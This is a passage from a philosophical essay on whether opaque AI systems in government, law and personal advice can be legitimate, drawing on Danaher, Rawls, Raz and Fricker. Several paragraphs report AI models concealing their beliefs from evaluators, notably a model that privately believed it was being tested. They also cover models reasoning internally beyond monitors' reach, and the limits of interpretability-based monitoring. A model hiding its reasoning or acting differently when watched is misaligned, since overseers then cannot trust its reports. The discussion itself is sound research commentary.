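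The American philosopher John Rawls had made a similar demand, which he called publicity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that everyone must be able to know and accept the principles of a just society, knowing that everyone else accepts them too. This rules out principles that work only if people don't know about them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had allowed such principles, since he thought it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. The logic used to refuse Rosa fails Rawls's test. If carers found out that reluctance is rewarded, they would all claim to be reluctant, and the system would stop working.

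Danaher thinks that people subject to the state's coercive power must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every detail of the calculation. Rosa would need to know that leaving her job counted against her, but not exactly how much. A defender of the system could say that it is enough for her to know the system's purpose, but Danaher disagrees.

Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep their programs secret. Systems that learn from data form rules that their makers often can't state. And programs are built on other programs, so understanding one of them isn't enough to understand the result. He illustrates the problem with Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. This saves space, but workers can't find anything without directions from the software. The example is less troubling than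 he suggests, because a customer can easily tell whether the right parcel arrived. It is harder to tell whether the right people got an allowance.

He also accepts that algorithms may be more accurate than officials, and perhaps less prejudiced. He therefore concludes that opacity is a drawback people must weigh against these benefits.

According to *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Danaher's argument is too simple because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. This seems right in Rosa's case. If she could take her claim to a panel that would look at it afresh, she would have much less reason to care how the system reached its first answer. But in practice opacity is hard to separate from such violations, because a right of appeal is of little use to someone who can't find out what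 to appeal against.

### Having no word for it

In the mid-1970s, Carmita Wood left her job in a physics department at Cornell University because a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons for leaving, and the office turned her down. She later met other women with similar stories, and they decided to call what had happened to them "sexual harassment".

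The English philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's story in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to explain what she calls hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves someone unable to make sense of an important part of her life, or to explain it to others. Fricker thinks the gap in Wood's case was unjust because women had less influence than men over which experiences got a name. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified may suffer just as much from the lack of a name, but that is bad luck rather than injustice.

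Rosa's society has words for claimants who cheat and claimants who are too rich, but none for people who lose out because others can rely on them. Without such a word, her complaint sounds like ordinary disappointment.

Wood's group found their word by comparing experiences. Rosa and her neighbours would find this harder, since each decision depends on a different combination of several hundred facts and the criteria change every month. If they collected 10,000 letters and gave them to an AI assistant, it might find in an afternoon that people who had left their jobs kept losing. But this works only if the pattern fits a concept that people can learn. If it didn't, even the officials would have no word for what the system was doing. That gap would result partly from somebody's choice to put the system in charge.

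### When the explanation needs explaining

Kulveit and colleagues fear that the same could happen to the law as a whole. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the rules might suit machines better than people, and citizens might need AI help to find out what the law required of them. Politicians would still vote, but they might ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law was. Anyone reviewing the systems' decisions might have to depend on more AI.

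Most people already need a lawyer to read a complicated statute. But other lawyers can dispute that lawyer's reading, and a judge has to choose between the readings in words all the lawyers understand. If Rosa's assistant tells her why the allowance office refused her, she has to trust the assistant. She could ask a second assistant to check the first, but then she would have to trust the second. Danaher considered giving every citizen a personal AI assistant and doubted it would solve the problem, partly because most people would have to rely on whoever had built it. He added that people who use a calculator get the answer without understanding the steps.

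Researchers face the same regress when they use one model to explain another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a language model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into words. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a passage of English, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the passage alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately. Translators do something similar when one puts a contract into Polish and a colleague who hasn't seen the original translates it back.

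This training doesn't directly reward the passage for being true. Two translators who know each other well might use private slang and still reproduce the contract perfectly. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with methods that didn't rely on the tool.

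Rosa doesn't need an endless series of assistants if she can independently check what the first one tells her. For example, she could submit the same application again, changed only to say that she still has her job, and see whether the office's answer changes. The office would have to allow test applications, and many offices wouldn't.

### Can it be reasonable to obey without understanding?

People often follow instructions they can't justify, and they are often right to. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that someone normally has legitimate authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by trying to weigh those reasons herself. In one of his examples, two people ask an arbitrator to decide their dispute based on the reasons that apply to them. They then treat his decision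 as settling the matter, since arbitration would be pointless if each kept acting on her own view of the case.

If Raz is right, Danaher's first premise is too strong, because authority can be justified even when the people under it can't follow its reasoning. Leah lives in the country where nearly everyone consults an AI system before marrying. She might have good reason to take its advice about Sam if couples who take its advice are happier.

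Raz's account still gives Rosa grounds for complaint. A legitimate authority has to help the people it directs act on their own reasons, but the allowance system was built to serve a hospital budget. Rosa has some reason to want public money to do as much good as possible, but she has other reasons that the system ignores. Raz also excluded from authority matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Marriage may be one of them, so Leah could be right to ignore good advice.

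It is also hard to know when the condition is met. A patient can judge her doctor's advice by whether she recovers. But if the system had shaped Leah's idea of a good marriage, her verdict on her own marriage would be weaker evidence, by Bernard Williams's principle.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Raz shows that people can sometimes do without understanding, but they may also be able to understand more than premise 4 suggests. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn chess ideas that AlphaZero had discovered. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person.

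The researchers searched for new concepts in three steps:

1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the preferred one.
2. They gave examples of the pattern to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the pattern only if that version learned to play similar positions better.
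3. They kept only patterns that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that 97.6% of the candidates failed the second step and 27.1% of the rest failed the third, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that involved the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they became better at finding the moves it would have chosen. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead brings its queen back and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps the advantage, even though it seems to abandon the attack.

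So an idea can be new to humanity without being beyond human understanding. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The method also discarded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so it could not find concepts that might be impossible to teach. The 97.6% doesn't measure how common such concepts are either, because a candidate could also fail for being useless or applying to only one position.

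The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues found it difficult to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. Learning from examples is good enough for winning at chess. But if a judge studied thousands of the allowance system's decisions until she could predict the next one, and even felt that it was right, she still couldn't write a judgment for Rosa to answer.

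### A proof that people trusted before they understood it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

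The Lean and Mathlib communities, the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several separate checking programs accepted the proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland had begun his own checks on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed, and that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

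Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. The regress still stops quickly here, because a checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't need to be able to find a proof, so people can write such a program and read it themselves. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their own computers.

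Mathematicians therefore knew what the proof established, and had excellent grounds for believing it, before anyone could have read the whole proof. If the allowance system could give Rosa a similar certificate, she might reasonably stop asking for its reasons.

### Why is there no such checker for values?

The Lean check depended on people agreeing about what the hypothesis says. Bernhard Riemann had already stated it, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could change it to make it easier to prove. To check the allowance system in the same way, people would first have to agree on a statement of what a fair allowance is. Rosa thinks the allowance should go to whoever bears the burden of care, while the ministry thinks it should go wherever it does the most good. No checker can settle their dispute, because they disagree about what the statement should be.

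People also treat moral principles differently from axioms. The Riemann proof uses only three standard axioms, and even a mathematician who doubts one of them can agree on what follows from it. In ethics, people often reject a principle because of what follows from it. If a philosopher shows that the principle of saving the greatest number would require a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five patients, most people decide that something is wrong with the principle. They are probably right, but this means a valid argument from a moral principle can be a reason to reject the principle as easily as a reason to accept the conclusion.

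An institution can change the standard by which people judge it, whereas proving a hypothesis doesn't change its meaning. If people learned from the allowance system that support should go where it changes behaviour, they might end up thinking the system had been fair to Rosa.

When people agree on what counts as a bad result, they can contest a practice without following the reasons for it. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis cast doubt on bloodletting without refuting the theory behind it. He counted his pneumonia patients and found that 44% of those bled in the first four days had died, compared with 25% of those bled later. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but his figures were a problem for any doctor who believed in early bleeding. Rosa's neighbours could do the same if the fathers of refused applicants kept getting bedsores. If families had learned to bargain before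 helping each other, that would be much harder to contest, because people might disagree about whether it was a bad result.

A machine could still check part of the allowance system's work, such as whether it applies its criteria the same way to everyone. That would be useful, but Robodebt would have passed such a check because it applied its mistaken rule consistently.

### What could keep a framework contestable?

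Interpretability researchers try to understand what goes on inside a model, and their goals have recently become more modest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

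Newer models have made the work more urgent, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

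Better tools could help distinguish steering from drift. They might show, for instance, whether Ana's assistant talked about boundaries in order to change her mind. They would help Rosa less, because her problem is the goal that parliament openly gave the system.

Publishing a model's intended values also helps people contest them. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why, and uses it in training. Critics can quote it and compare it with what Claude does, which goes some way towards meeting Rawls's demand for publicity. But a model may not follow the reasons its makers publish. Lindsey writes that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Publishing the constitution also doesn't give users a vote on its next version.

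In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. The experiment showed that members of the public can help write a model's principles, but the company still decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Voters also can't easily foresee the effects of a principle once a model has applied it in millions of conversations. Ashery's naming game produced a similarly unplanned result, in which populations of agents tended to settle on the letter M although nobody had told them to favour it.

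People can also compare rival models. If one assistant calls Rosa's evenings a load and another calls them time with her father, she will see that each is only one way of describing them. Comparison won't reveal a slant that all the models share, and the three models in Rahman's experiment may have shared one. It also doesn't help much with institutions. Rosa can easily switch assistants, but she can't switch allowance offices because her country has only one.

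In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that people and superintelligent systems shape values together. They expect human values to adapt as AI develops, but want people to make the final decisions, with AI helping to explain where its values differ from theirs. They are right that human values change. But if AI helps to change people's values and also writes the explanations they rely on, giving people the final decision protects them less than it seems to.

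The European Union has given people some protection against fully automated decisions since 1995. Danaher doubts that human review of this kind could solve the problem, because reviewers can't assess a decision they can't interpret. If only a few experts can interpret it, those experts end up ruling in place of the algorithm. These are good reasons not to rely on someone checking each of the allowance system's decisions, but they matter less if people can replace the whole system when they dislike what it does.

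Keeping that power depends partly on administrative rules. Parliament could make the allowance criteria expire every two years unless it voted to renew them. It could write down in advance which results would count as failure, applying the philosophical corrigibility that Pollak and colleagues recommend for individuals. It could also pay enough officials to keep deciding some claims by hand, so that the skill wasn't lost. All this would cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that no longer depended on its citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

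Rosa might be helped most by a rule that kept the old 35-hour test in a single region. She could then point out, without understanding the AI system, that a daughter 20 miles away with the same savings and an equally ill father was getting the allowance.
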